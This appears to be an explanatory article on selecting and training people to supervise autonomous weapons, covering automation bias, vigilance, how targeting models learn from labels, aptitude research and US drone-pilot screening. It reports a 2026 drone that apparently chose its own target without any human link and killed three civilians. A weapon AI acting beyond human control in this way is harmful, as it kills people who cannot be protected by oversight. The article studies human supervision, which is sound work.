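# Selecting and training people to supervise autonomous weapons, and what machines learn from their decisions

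## What the supervisor of an autonomous weapon does

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Some air defence guns have fired at incoming missiles this way for decades. Some recent drones also do this, using a camera and a small onboard computer to search the ground for vehicles or fuel tanks. Armed forces often keep a person, the operator, in charge of such weapons during the attack. The operator watches and directs the weapon and can stop or change what it does.

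The definition follows the one that the American government has used since 2012, which Enemark calls broad in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to a committee of the British Parliament. Other states prefer narrower wording, and Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the same committee, doubts that they will ever agree, because each favours a definition that suits its interests. Under the broad definition, the person who switches on the weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. This is because the surroundings trigger the weapon, as Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

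A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions, which a person can accept or reject. The British army's Asgard programme is to provide such software. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* lists 26 companies that the Ministry of Defence chose for the work in January 2026. American forces used another such system, Maven, in the 2026 war with Iran, as War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* recounts. This software differs from an autonomous weapon in that a person makes the final decision. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, holds that a system is not autonomous as such if it uses machine learning to find a target but leaves a person to decide whether to attack.

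Operators of both kinds of system exercise supervisory control, which means they direct and monitor a computer that does the task. An airline pilot does the same while the autopilot flies.

Supervision is one of three kinds of human control that Boulanin and colleagues describe. People can restrict the weapon, for example by limiting its types of target, search area and running time. They can restrict the setting, by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. They can also supervise the weapon, watching it during use and intervening. Commanders and engineers decide most of the restrictions before launch, and the operator has to work within them. Puscas sees the operator's role as a backup for when the other controls fail or the situation on the ground no longer fits the plan.

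### One engagement, in the loop and on the loop

How much the operator can do depends on what the weapon does without the operator's input. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only if that person authorises it, whereas with a human on the loop, it fires unless that person stops it. Suppose the radar of an air defence battery guarding an airfield picks up an object 30 kilometres away. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second would arrive in two minutes, and a missile four times as fast would arrive in thirty seconds.

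Suppose first that the operator is in the loop.

- **Detect.** The software turns the radar echo into a moving symbol on a screen. The operator can change the sector that the radar searches or ask a neighbouring unit what it sees, but can do nothing about an object that every sensor misses.
- **Identify.** The software compares the object's speed, height, course and radio replies with stored profiles and classifies it, say as a hostile missile. The operator can check flight plans, call the aircraft by radio and overrule the classification.
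- **Decide.** The software recommends an attack and waits. The operator can approve, refuse, delay or ask a superior. If the operator does nothing, the battery does not fire.
- **Fire.** After approval the computer times the launch and steers the interceptor. The operator has little left to adjust.
- **Abort.** Some interceptors obey a command to turn away or destroy themselves as long as the radio link holds. Others are beyond recall once they have left the launcher.

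When the same operator is on the loop, detection does not change, but identification matters far more, because a wrong classification can now start a launch by itself unless the operator corrects it first. The operator no longer decides whether to fire at each object. Someone made that decision earlier, in general terms, by setting the classes of target, the zone and the hours in which the battery may fire. The operator can only veto a launch within a time limit, and the launch goes ahead if they do nothing. Once the interceptor is in the air, the operator can abort it only if the weapon allows that. Shutting the battery down at this point is too late to protect the aircraft already under attack, though it protects the next one.

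Strictly speaking, only the second arrangement uses the battery as an autonomous weapon. The main reason to choose it is speed. POST, the office that briefs the British Parliament on science and technology, notes that automatic air defences react faster than a human operator can, and cites an estimate that 89 countries have them. These systems also have a narrower task than a drone that searches a town for targets. War on the Rocks describes them as completing an attack without human intervention, but only within parameters that a human set in advance.

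The in-the-loop arrangement is safer if the operator examines each recommendation. An operator who approves every recommendation within a second or two adds little except a delay.

### Why watching a machine differs from doing the task

One difficulty is staying alert. In experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in even steps and to report the rare double step. Within about half an hour they were missing noticeably more double steps than at the start. Psychologists call this loss of alertness the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's watchers sat alone and in no danger, so his results can't be used to predict how long a missile crew stays alert. But a quiet shift in front of a radar screen involves the same long waits and rare signals that produced the decline.

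An operator must understand the situation as well as pay attention to it. Mica Endsley, an engineer and one of the experts whom Puscas interviewed, divides situation awareness into three parts: noticing the relevant objects, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what they will do next. People who track aircraft by hand acquire all three because they cannot do the work without them, but an operator who watches software do the tracking sees finished symbols and may never ask why a symbol has its colour. When something goes wrong, this operator must work out the situation before acting, and in the example above the whole engagement lasts two minutes at best. Distance makes understanding the situation harder because, as Puscas notes, the operator of a remote weapon perceives its surroundings only through the interface, meaning the screens and controls.

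The machine deals with routine cases, and the operator has to step in on the rare occasions when it handles one badly. Suppose the software classifies 99.5 per cent of objects correctly and an operator sees twenty objects in a shift. The operator will meet one error every ten shifts, on average, and fewer as the software improves. Someone who accepts every classification will be right nearly all the time and will save effort, but will get almost no practice at correcting the machine's errors, which is the reason the job exists.

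Most research on these problems concerns automation, meaning machines that follow fixed and predictable rules. Puscas argues that its lessons still apply to autonomous weapons, because operators often cannot tell an automated system from an autonomous one and face much the same problems with both. That seems right, but autonomous systems are also less predictable, so studies of autopilots and factory controls may well understate how hard it is to follow what an autonomous weapon is doing.

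Operators can err by trusting the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a small drone is plainly visible on the camera feed, but no alarm sounds and the operator lets it pass. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong recommendation despite other evidence. For example, the screen shows a hostile missile, and the operator approves the shot even though the flight plan shows an airliner on that course. American Patriot missile crews did shoot down allied aircraft in 2003.

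Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which the operator rejects the machine's output even when it is more reliable than the operator's own judgment. After one embarrassing false alarm, for instance, an operator might dismiss the next ten warnings, even though nine of them are correct. The goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on the machine as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. Telling operators to be more sceptical in general does not produce calibrated trust, because it reduces automation bias but increases algorithm aversion.

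### How a model learns from labelled examples

The software that classifies a target is usually a machine-learning model. Its developers train it on examples rather than writing rules for recognising a tank. They collect many images and label each one with the answer the model should give, such as "military vehicle" or "civilian car". The model is a large formula with adjustable numbers, which are arbitrary at first, so its early answers are useless. A training program compares each answer with the label, measures the error, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce it. After many thousands of repetitions the answers mostly match the labels, and the developers test the model on images they held back. In the field the model applies the finished formula to new camera images. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told the Ukrainian news agency UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication*,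 that a drone with such software compares what its camera sees with examples loaded beforehand and steers accordingly, without understanding the situation as an operator would. Most models stay fixed after training, but some go on learning from new data in use. Ayeza Areej warns in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that this makes an earlier safety test less informative. Either way, training rewards agreement with the labels, so if a label is wrong, the model learns the wrong answer and nothing in the procedure corrects it.

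### Where weapon autonomy stands in late 2026

In the war in Ukraine, a person still usually picks the target. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the operator finds and marks a target, and software takes over for the last seconds so that the drone stays on course when jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both sides use it routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It added that a human decides to use the technology, which is weaker than saying that a human chooses every target.

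Some drones can do more without an operator. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that the Ukrainian army's Saker Scout searches for infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment. Russia's Lancet may also attack without an operator choosing the target, but the newspaper says it is unclear how much humans are involved.

The best-documented case of a drone attacking with no human link is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which The New York Times investigated. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and Hindustan Times both relay the newspaper's findings, so they are not independent confirmations. Russian operators sent about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres behind the front. One missed, hit an apartment building and killed three people.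 Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage found cameras but no antenna for reaching an operator. In two of the drones they also found a small Nvidia computer, whose unencrypted memory showed what the developers had trained the software to attack.

The deaths are a fact. Ukrainian commanders and specialists concluded that the drones flew without a pilot; they belong to one side in the war but have physical evidence. The most likely interpretation is that the software was aiming at the station's propane tanks, but this is not established. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Earlier cases may have gone undocumented because they left no readable wreckage.

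An earlier Ukrainian case has much weaker support because it rests on the word of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who develops such drones. He says that ten drones lost their communications link, chose their own targets and attacked. According to Homeland Security Newswire, they reportedly killed Russian soldiers. Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку* ("Without an operator and without a link"), traces the story to the magazine New Scientist and dates the trial to about two years before.

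In both accounts, nobody could have aborted the attack. The third kind of human control does not exist for a drone without a radio link, so people can control it only through choices made before launch. Better selection and training of supervisors therefore matter only for weapons that keep a link. An expert whom UNN interviewed expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term, partly because a drone that makes an error on a long flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

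Britain is debating how far to keep that human role. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The phrase does not specify who must do what, or when. At the end of May 2026 the Financial Times reported that ministers were re-examining whether humans must always choose the targets, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must also be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not hold back. He insisted that this was consistent with existing policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes the argument as part of a wider debate among NATO countries.

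Britain's official position has not changed. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* quotes the defence minister Luke Pollard as telling parliament that weapons which select and engage targets must provide for human involvement. No treaty obliges Britain to keep to this. Talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). Russia blocked the mandate, and two European diplomats told Politico that Britain was among the states resisting it.

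Armed forces will keep relying on supervisors for many of these weapons, under rules that the forces largely write themselves. They have to decide whom to choose for a job that is mostly waiting but occasionally requires overruling a machine within seconds, and how to train those people when the work offers so little practice in the cases that matter. They also need to know what machines learn from the supervisors' recorded decisions. Armies already treat such data from the battlefield as worth trading. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that Britain obtained access to Ukraine's battlefield data in August 2026 to train its own military AI.

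## Which abilities predict good supervision

Some people supervise a machine much better than others, and tests given before any training may reveal part of the difference. If so, armed forces could get better operators by choosing them more carefully. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of earlier experiments to look for such tests on behalf of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Interpreting its figures requires some idea of how useful a correlation is for selecting recruits.

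### How much a test can predict

Predictive validity is the correlation between scores on a selection test and later performance. It is 0 for a test that predicts no better than drawing lots and 1 for a test that ranks everyone perfectly. If the correlation is negative, people with high scores tend to perform worse, and the test is just as useful because a recruiter can prefer low scores.

Suppose 100 recruits apply for 20 places, and the force takes the 20 with the highest scores on a test of validity 0.43. If scores follow a bell curve, the top fifth average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected performance is 0.43 × 1.40 = 0.60 standard deviations above that of the whole group, so the average recruit chosen this way should outperform about 73 per cent of the applicants.

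That is a worthwhile gain, but the test is much less useful for predicting how any one person will perform. It explains about 18 per cent of the variation in performance, a figure found by squaring its validity. The other 82 per cent comes from motivation, experience, luck and other things the test doesn't measure. About a quarter of the 20 chosen recruits would still perform below the average applicant.

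The gain also depends on how many people apply, and even a good test helps little when a force is short of volunteers. If the force needs 80 of the same 100 recruits, it can reject only the weakest fifth, and the test raises expected performance by 0.15 standard deviations.

### How the Air Force study worked

Brady and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies into one estimate, because existing experiments were small and had conflicting results. They searched three databases and the reference lists of related papers, and included studies that measured at least one of the personal characteristics and one of the outcomes they were interested in. For their main question, performance with automation, participants also had to work with a system that did part of the task. The researchers checked this in each study's method section and excluded studies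 in which people flew a drone entirely by remote control. Their main results therefore apply more closely to supervising weapons than most research on drone pilots does.

Many of the studies were not designed to examine personality and did not report the correlations. The researchers calculated the missing correlations from other statistics where they could and otherwise asked the original authors for them. When a study contained several overlapping measures, they merged these into a single figure. They then averaged the correlations using a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation can differ between studies, and gave more weight to larger samples.

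They ran two more analyses on tasks that supervisors perform, one on monitoring (watching for rare signals over a long period) and one on multitasking (switching between several tasks). Many of the experiments they drew on involved no automation. They also planned to analyze teamwork between people and machines, but too few studies existed. This gap matters less here, because they do not count merely supervising a machine as teamwork.

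The strongest predictor of performance with automation was spatial ability, with a correlation of 0.52. Four other characteristics can be compared across all three kinds of task, and fluid intelligence across two:

| Characteristic | Performance with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Fluid intelligence | no studies found | 0.40 | 0.42 |
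| Attentional control | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

In the monitoring results the researchers twice write "multitasking" where they evidently mean monitoring, since the multitasking results follow separately with different numbers.

### Mental abilities

Spatial ability is the capacity to turn and rearrange shapes in the mind. In the Cube Comparison Test, a person sees drawings of two lettered cubes and decides whether they could show the same cube from different sides. An air defence operator needs a similar ability to picture where an aircraft will be in thirty seconds from a flat map of moving symbols. But the high correlation may partly reflect the tasks the experimenters chose, because earlier studies link spatial ability to visual scanning tasks, such as spotting targets and editing routes on a map. Spatial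 ability could matter less if the display showed the same information as a list of warnings.

Working memory holds and processes the information a person needs for the current task. In a typical test, a person remembers a growing string of letters while solving a small problem between one letter and the next. An operator who wonders whether a "hostile missile" is really an airliner has to keep its course, its height and the flight plan in mind together, with perhaps a minute to decide. Brady and colleagues also cite evidence that people with more working memory stay alert better through long periods when nothing happens.

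Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The best-known test of it, Raven's matrices, asks people to choose the piece that completes an abstract pattern. The table's cell for fluid intelligence and performance with automation is empty, which is an important gap because fluid intelligence was the best mental predictor of both monitoring and multitasking. It may well predict performance with automation too, since a machine's unexpected error is almost by definition an unfamiliar problem. General mental ability, a broader measure, predicts performance in most occupations, though recent estimates are considerably lower than the older ones that the Air Force researchers cite.

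Attentional control is the ability to focus on one thing and shift to another when needed. Simulator studies have linked it to better situation awareness and less complacency (failing to keep checking what an automated system does). Researchers usually measure attentional control with a questionnaire in which people rate their own concentration. Recruits who want the job have more reason to exaggerate than laboratory volunteers do, so the correlation of 0.33 may not hold in real selection.

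A force can't add these validities together, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. A second test is worth adding mainly when it measures something different. If scores for spatial ability and working memory correlated at 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the best combination of the two tests would have a validity of about 0.56, barely above the 0.52 of the spatial test alone.

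### Personality

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five, which they measure by asking people how well short statements describe them. One of these traits, conscientiousness, means being self-disciplined, careful, reliable and organised. Its correlation with performance under automation is 0.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.42, so it could be nearly useless as a predictor or as good as working memory. If a force took the most conscientious fifth of its applicants, the expected gain in performance could be from 0.11 to 0.59 standard deviations.

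The wide interval may come from mixing different tasks. Conscientious people were better at monitoring but slightly worse at multitasking. The correlation with multitasking was −0.07, which explains about half a per cent of the variation, but it was negative in every study in that group. One explanation is that careful people like to check the details and finish the work themselves, which slows them down when many tasks compete for attention. Lin (2017) built a simulation in which one operator manages several drones. Brady and colleagues report that conscientiousness was the only Big Five trait associated with less reliance on the automation under high workload in that simulation. The conscientious participants were also less accurate and missed more tasks. They showed a mild form of algorithm aversion, which the Air Force researchers think training could correct.

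The value of conscientiousness therefore seems to depend on the post. It could help someone who watches one air defence battery through a quiet night, but might not help someone who directs twenty drones at once.

Neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and insecure, has a weak but consistent negative correlation with all three kinds of performance. The usual explanation is that anxiety takes up working memory. According to the Air Force review, operators who reported more distress detected fewer targets in *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues, 2019). But some multitasking studies measured stress tolerance directly and found almost no correlation with performance (0.03), which does not fit the working memory explanation.

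The evidence on the remaining traits is thin. Outgoing people were somewhat worse at monitoring (−0.15), but for performance with automation the interval for extraversion runs from −0.44 to 0.36, so the trait could help, hurt or make no difference. Openness to experience made no clear difference. Agreeableness correlated at 0.15 with performance under automation, which the researchers attribute to agreeable people being more trusting. This is a concern when selecting weapon supervisors, because a trusting person scores well in an experiment where the machine is usually right, but the same trust can lead to automation bias when the machine is wrong.

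People's usual way of coping with stress predicted how well they monitored better than any Big Five trait. Those who tackle the source of the stress monitored better (0.34), and those who try to ignore it monitored worse (−0.33). These figures also come from self-report questionnaires.

### Boredom

In the meta-analysis, boredom proneness, which researchers often measure with a 28-item questionnaire, has a correlation of +0.31 with performance under automation. One would expect a negative correlation, since boredom is a common complaint among drone operators. Brady and colleagues describe the trait as a liability throughout, citing research that links it to failures of sustained attention. They attribute its "strong correlation" to the difficulty of staying attentive, but they don't explain why the correlation is positive.

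Perhaps some studies scored the questionnaire so that high numbers meant resistance to boredom, or counted errors and slow reactions as "performance". Or people who bore easily may really have done better in short, busy experiments. The published explanation doesn't show which is true. Choosing the most boredom-prone fifth of applicants would raise expected performance by more than 0.4 standard deviations if the sign is right and lower it by as much if the sign is wrong. Until someone rechecks the original data, a force should not use this figure to select for or against proneness to boredom.

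Experiments on boredom are rare because they need hours of near inactivity. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports one conducted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each participant spent four hours supervising a simulated group of drones that planned most of their own work but made some mistakes. The system needed a person's input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, participants chose areas for four drones to search, colour-coded each target as hostile or friendly, and ordered the drones to fire at hostile ones. The researchers filmed participants to see when they were paying attention to the screen.

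On average the participants were distracted for almost half the time, reading, eating or looking at their phones. The best performer paid the most attention, but the second best scored only 1 per cent lower and was distracted for almost a third of the session. He kept returning his attention to the screen and gave the automation just enough help when it needed it. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

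Some operators apparently manage boredom by timing their attention well, which weakens the case for selecting only people who never lose concentration. This worked in a simulation where the penalty for delay was lost points, but an air defence operator who looks away for a minute may lose half or all of the time available for an engagement.

*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) is a master's thesis from the same laboratory, supervised by Cummings. Its experiment is so similar that the two studies should not count as independent confirmation. Hart found that operators who paid more attention performed better, especially at tracking targets, and that attention declined as the mission went on. Participants also did considerably more than the system required, which helped them find and destroy targets but made it harder for the automation to track those targets.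 So a bored supervisor may neglect the machine or interfere with it, and a questionnaire on boredom proneness can't show which will happen.

### Video games

The recruiting idea that gets the most attention is to look for people who play video games. They are used to following several moving objects on a screen, and there are far more of them than trained pilots. In the meta-analysis, gaming experience correlated at 0.30 with performance under automation. Brady and colleagues also cite McKinley and colleagues' 2011 comparison of gamers and pilots as evidence that gaming experience predicts performance with autonomous systems.

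More recent work supports this for busy tasks. *Gaming experience predicts UAS operator performance and workload* (2022) found that experienced gamers performed better on several measures in simulated search and rescue missions and felt less burdened. Men's and women's results also differed, but nearly all the differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for gaming experience. A force that screened recruits by hours of play would probably turn away many women only because they had less practice with this kind of display.

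*Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions* (Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, 2017) tested the judgment of sixty gamers, private pilots and professional pilots. Each made 21 decisions during a simulated civilian cargo flight, at three levels of danger. According to the University of Liverpool, where Wheatcroft worked, the gamers were less overconfident overall, and their confidence matched their accuracy at every level of danger. Supervisors need this match to know when to ask for a second opinion. All three groups felt more confident in decisions that the aircraft controlled than in those where they intervened. If weapon operators feel the same way, they may hesitate to overrule the machine even when they should.

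But participants with more gaming experience were worse at destroying hostile targets in Hart's four-hour mission, where little happened. This is a single result from a thesis, but Hart's mission resembles a guard shift more closely than a busy search mission does. Gaming experience may hurt performance when there is very little to do, even if it helps on busier missions.

It is unclear why gaming experience predicts performance. Games might train useful skills, or people who already have those skills might enjoy games more. Brady and colleagues criticise the research behind the first explanation, much of which compared heavy players with people who had never played. They cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Sala and colleagues, which found only weak correlations between skill at games and mental ability and no evidence that playing improves it. Researchers also lack an agreed way to measure gaming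 experience, and they define types of game inconsistently. Tests of spatial ability and working memory measure the relevant skills more directly, have higher validity, and leave applicants less room to exaggerate.

### Who notices when the machine is wrong

The characteristics above predict overall performance, but a weapon supervisor's most important task is to notice and reject the rare wrong recommendation.

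Beliefs about machines could affect how well people supervise them. The perfect automation schema is a set of such beliefs. It combines high expectations, measured by agreement with statements such as "Automated systems have 100% perfect performance", with all-or-none thinking, the view that a machine that makes one error is broken. High expectations suggest a risk of automation bias, and all-or-none thinking suggests a risk of algorithm aversion after the first false alarm.

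So far the evidence concerns trust more than performance. In the meta-analysis, high expectations correlated moderately with trust, and all-or-none thinking almost not at all. But a single average could hide a change over time. Merritt and colleagues, whose 2015 study the Air Force researchers cite, found that all-or-none thinkers trusted a machine more at first and lost trust faster once it made errors. The trust estimates also come from one group of researchers, and the questionnaire needs further development, so the schema is not ready for use in selection.

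*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment at George Mason University that directly measured how people respond to wrong advice. The experiment tested whether a gene could predict automation bias. The gene influences the balance of two chemical messengers, dopamine and norepinephrine, in the part of the brain behind the forehead that supports working memory. The researchers expected people with relatively more dopamine to cope better with a fallible machine. From 795 people whose genes they had analysed, they picked 50 with variants linked to more dopamine and 50 with variants linked to less.

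Each participant played a commander looking at a map with three enemy units, six friendly artillery units and a headquarters. They had ten seconds to decide which enemy was the most dangerous and which artillery unit should attack it. They did this alone for 50 trials. Then a computer gave them advice, which was correct in all of the next 50 trials and in 80 per cent of the 200 after that. They could accept the advice without checking it, or press a button to see the distances it was based on.

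The two groups were about equally accurate when working alone, at 83.9 and 82.5 per cent, and equally accurate when the advice was right, at about 91 per cent in the last 200 trials. But in the 40 trials with wrong advice, the higher-dopamine group was 86.5 per cent accurate and the other group 75.4 per cent. The average participant made five or six mistakes in the first group and about ten in the second.

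How the better group checked the advice is more useful than the gene itself. They asked for the distances more than twice as often as the others when the advice was wrong, but no more often when it was right. They seem to have noticed from the map that something was off and then looked closer, as calibrated trust requires, whereas people who were merely suspicious would have checked everything.

The gene itself is a poor basis for selection. The researchers left out everyone with intermediate combinations of variants, which made the difference look larger than it would among ordinary applicants. They asked for replication in bigger samples before firm conclusions were drawn, and noted that later meta-analyses had found only weak and inconsistent effects for a similar gene. Many links between single genes and behaviour reported in that period were not confirmed by larger studies. The researchers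 suspect that the gene acts through working memory, which they did not measure in these participants. If they are right, a memory test would be cheaper than a genetic one and would raise fewer ethical problems. One of their earlier studies found that working memory predicted how well people used automation in a simulated air defence task.

### From the simulator to the weapon

Two years after the Air Force study, a review of experiments on supervising several vehicles, *Participant Characteristics in Human-in-the-Loop Studies with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles including Aircraft* (2022), concluded that the qualities such a supervisor needs "remain unclear". Poor measurement is part of the reason. Many automation experiments use very short personality questionnaires, some with only ten items for all five traits, and often do not report their reliability. An unreliable questionnaire makes a real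 correlation look weaker. If the true correlation is 0.30 and the questionnaire's reliability is 0.50, the study will find about 0.21 on average (0.30 multiplied by the square root of 0.50). The weak results for personality may therefore be underestimates. Small samples also add random error, which can make a correlation look stronger or weaker than it is.

The choice of outcome causes a bigger problem for weapons, because a test validated against overall accuracy could entirely miss differences in people's ability to spot wrong advice. In the experiment on wrong advice, the two groups differed by 11 percentage points when the fallible computer was wrong, but by only 2.3 points over all 200 trials with it. With a machine that errs once in 200 recommendations, the same 11-point gap would change overall accuracy by about 0.06 points. Brady and colleagues expect future systems to make fewer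 but more complex errors, which would make the ability to spot them both more important and harder to measure.

Laboratory tasks also leave out the decision to kill. MIT News reports that conscientiousness was common among the best performers in the four-hour experiment, but Cummings doubted that such people would necessarily do well in combat, because they might hesitate to fire. This may be less of a concern for supervisors of autonomous weapons, since the weapon may fire unless they stop it. Reluctance to kill could even help, provided that it leads them to veto an attack in time instead of checking further. Simulations that award points for destroying coloured targets can't show whether it would.

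None of these studies compares test scores with how well people supervise weapons in war, and doing so would be hard even with full access to military records. Suppose two operators each work 200 shifts a year and meet one machine error every ten shifts, or 20 a year. One catches 80 per cent of such errors on average, and the other catches 60 per cent. In about one year out of ten, the weaker operator would catch at least as many as the stronger one by chance. Even this comparison assumes that someone later establishes what each object really was, which may be impossible after a strike behind enemy lines.

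The practical alternative is to create errors deliberately by placing wrong recommendations in a simulated shift. The examiner knows the right answer to each and can give every recruit the same cases. Brady and colleagues similarly suggest selecting people with direct tests of monitoring and multitasking, because such tests resemble the job. In one existing program, people memorise letters, do arithmetic, watch a display and listen for tones all at once. The researchers found little work that compares scores on such tests with performance alongside autonomous systems. For now, tests of spatial ability and working memory have the best evidence for general screening, but a force that wants to know who will overrule a faulty machine has to test that separately.

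## How armed forces screen candidates

About 6,000 people a year take the aptitude tests for pilots and flight officers in the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard, according to Coyne (2025). Drone crew selection grew out of tests like these because the first drone operators already knew how to fly. The US Air Force has since given its pilot tests to newcomers, and the US Navy has developed a separate set. Both services look for people who will learn to operate a vehicle, which is only part of supervising an autonomous weapon.

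### Becoming a drone pilot in the US Air Force

At first the Air Force had no selection procedure for drone pilots. It retrained pilots of crewed aircraft, assuming they needed only a course on the particular drone. This took pilots away from other squadrons and became too expensive as demand for drones grew. In 2009 the Air Force opened Undergraduate Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Training, a course for officers who had never flown. A review by Carretta, of the Air Force Research Laboratory, and Raymond King (2015) describes how candidates get in.

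The first stage selects candidates for aptitude. Candidates sit the Air Force Officer Qualifying Test, whose pilot score includes knowledge of aviation and the reading of cockpit instruments. They also take the Test of Basic Aviation Skills, which includes tracking a target with a joystick. A formula called the Pilot Candidate Selection Method combines the results into one score and gives credit for any flying experience. The aptitude requirements are the same as for pilots of crewed aircraft.

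The second stage rules out candidates on medical grounds. It consists of a physical examination, a review of medical records, psychological tests and an interview. The psychological tests have no pass mark. A licensed psychologist weighs the results and decides whether the candidate has a disqualifying condition under Air Force rules. The process can keep out someone with a serious disorder, but it doesn't rank healthy candidates by how patient or careful they are.

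The aptitude tests predict who will pass the course. Carretta (2013), in *Predictive validity of pilot selection instruments for remotely piloted aircraft training outcome*, compared the test scores of 139 students with their course results. The pilot score had a validity of 0.38 and the combined score had a validity of 0.48, which are similar to the values for crewed aircraft training.

The Air Force set no minimum for the combined score. Of the 139 students, 104 passed (74.8 per cent) and 35 failed. Carretta calculated that a minimum of 25 would have kept out 12 of those who failed and raised the pass rate to 80.2 per cent. With 23 failures remaining, that rate implies about 93 passes, so the minimum would also have kept out about 11 students who passed. Losing nearly one successful student for every failure avoided makes sense only if failures are expensive and other applicants are waiting.

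The tests may be more useful than these validities suggest, because the Air Force had already turned away applicants with low pilot scores. When a group is similar to begin with, a test has less variation to explain. Trainee pilots of crewed aircraft, for example, have an average IQ of 120, and their scores vary less than half as much as those of the general population. (A uniform group of operators can also affect the data that models learn from.)

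Personality tests have added little. In one study Carretta discusses, researchers correctly classified the results of 57 per cent of students without personality scores and 75 per cent with them. But the study used many personality scales on a small sample, so some were likely to fit by chance. In another study, personality scores did not help predict who would finish the course, though openness to experience slightly improved predictions of grades in the students' first training on a particular drone.

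Course results may be the wrong way to judge personality tests. Carretta cites research on US Army trainees in which mental tests best predicted technical skill, while temperament best predicted effort and leadership. A weapon supervisor who keeps checking the screen through an uneventful night shows effort more than technical skill. A busy training course gives little chance to observe that kind of effort, so a trait could matter a great deal on duty and still not predict who passes.

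To stop applicants from exaggerating, the US Army's personality test, the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System, makes them choose between two statements that sound equally flattering. Other tests include questions that detect exaggeration, so an examiner can correct or disregard the score.

### How the work differs from piloting an aircraft

In a job analysis, analysts break a job into tasks and ask people who know the work which abilities it requires. *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)* (Pagan, Astwood and Phillips, 2014), by three US Navy researchers, compares two such analyses, one of naval drone operators and one of student pilots. Experts had rated each characteristic from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important), and the researchers kept those with an average above 4.

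Forty-two characteristics passed this threshold for drone operators and 67 for student pilots, with 38 in common. The four that passed only for drone operators were written expression, interpersonal skills, organisation and technical troubleshooting. Even among the shared characteristics, some ratings differed noticeably:

| Characteristic | Drone operators | Student pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Dependability | 4.74 | 4.68 |
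| Deliberation | 4.50 | 4.20 |
| Written comprehension | 4.48 | 4.08 |
| Handling emergencies | 4.57 | 4.92 |
| Stress tolerance | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Work motivation | 4.13 | 4.88 |

In these ratings, drone operators read, write and deliberate more than pilots and spend less time in physical danger. Pagan and colleagues point out that automated systems handle many emergencies on a drone, leaving the operator to find out what went wrong. This role is already close to supervisory control. The differences are only a rough guide because the drone ratings describe people doing the job, while the pilot ratings describe students in their first phase of training.

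Hand-eye coordination, depth perception and fine control of the aircraft were important for pilots but not for drone operators, many of whom use a mouse instead of a stick and can't feel the aircraft move. Pagan and colleagues suspect that pilots' habits may even interfere with operating drones. They cite accident research in which the Predator, flown by trained pilots, had significantly more accidents involving human error than the Shadow, flown by enlisted soldiers without flying experience. But the two drones also differ in size, controls and missions, so the comparison doesn't show that the pilots' background caused the accidents.

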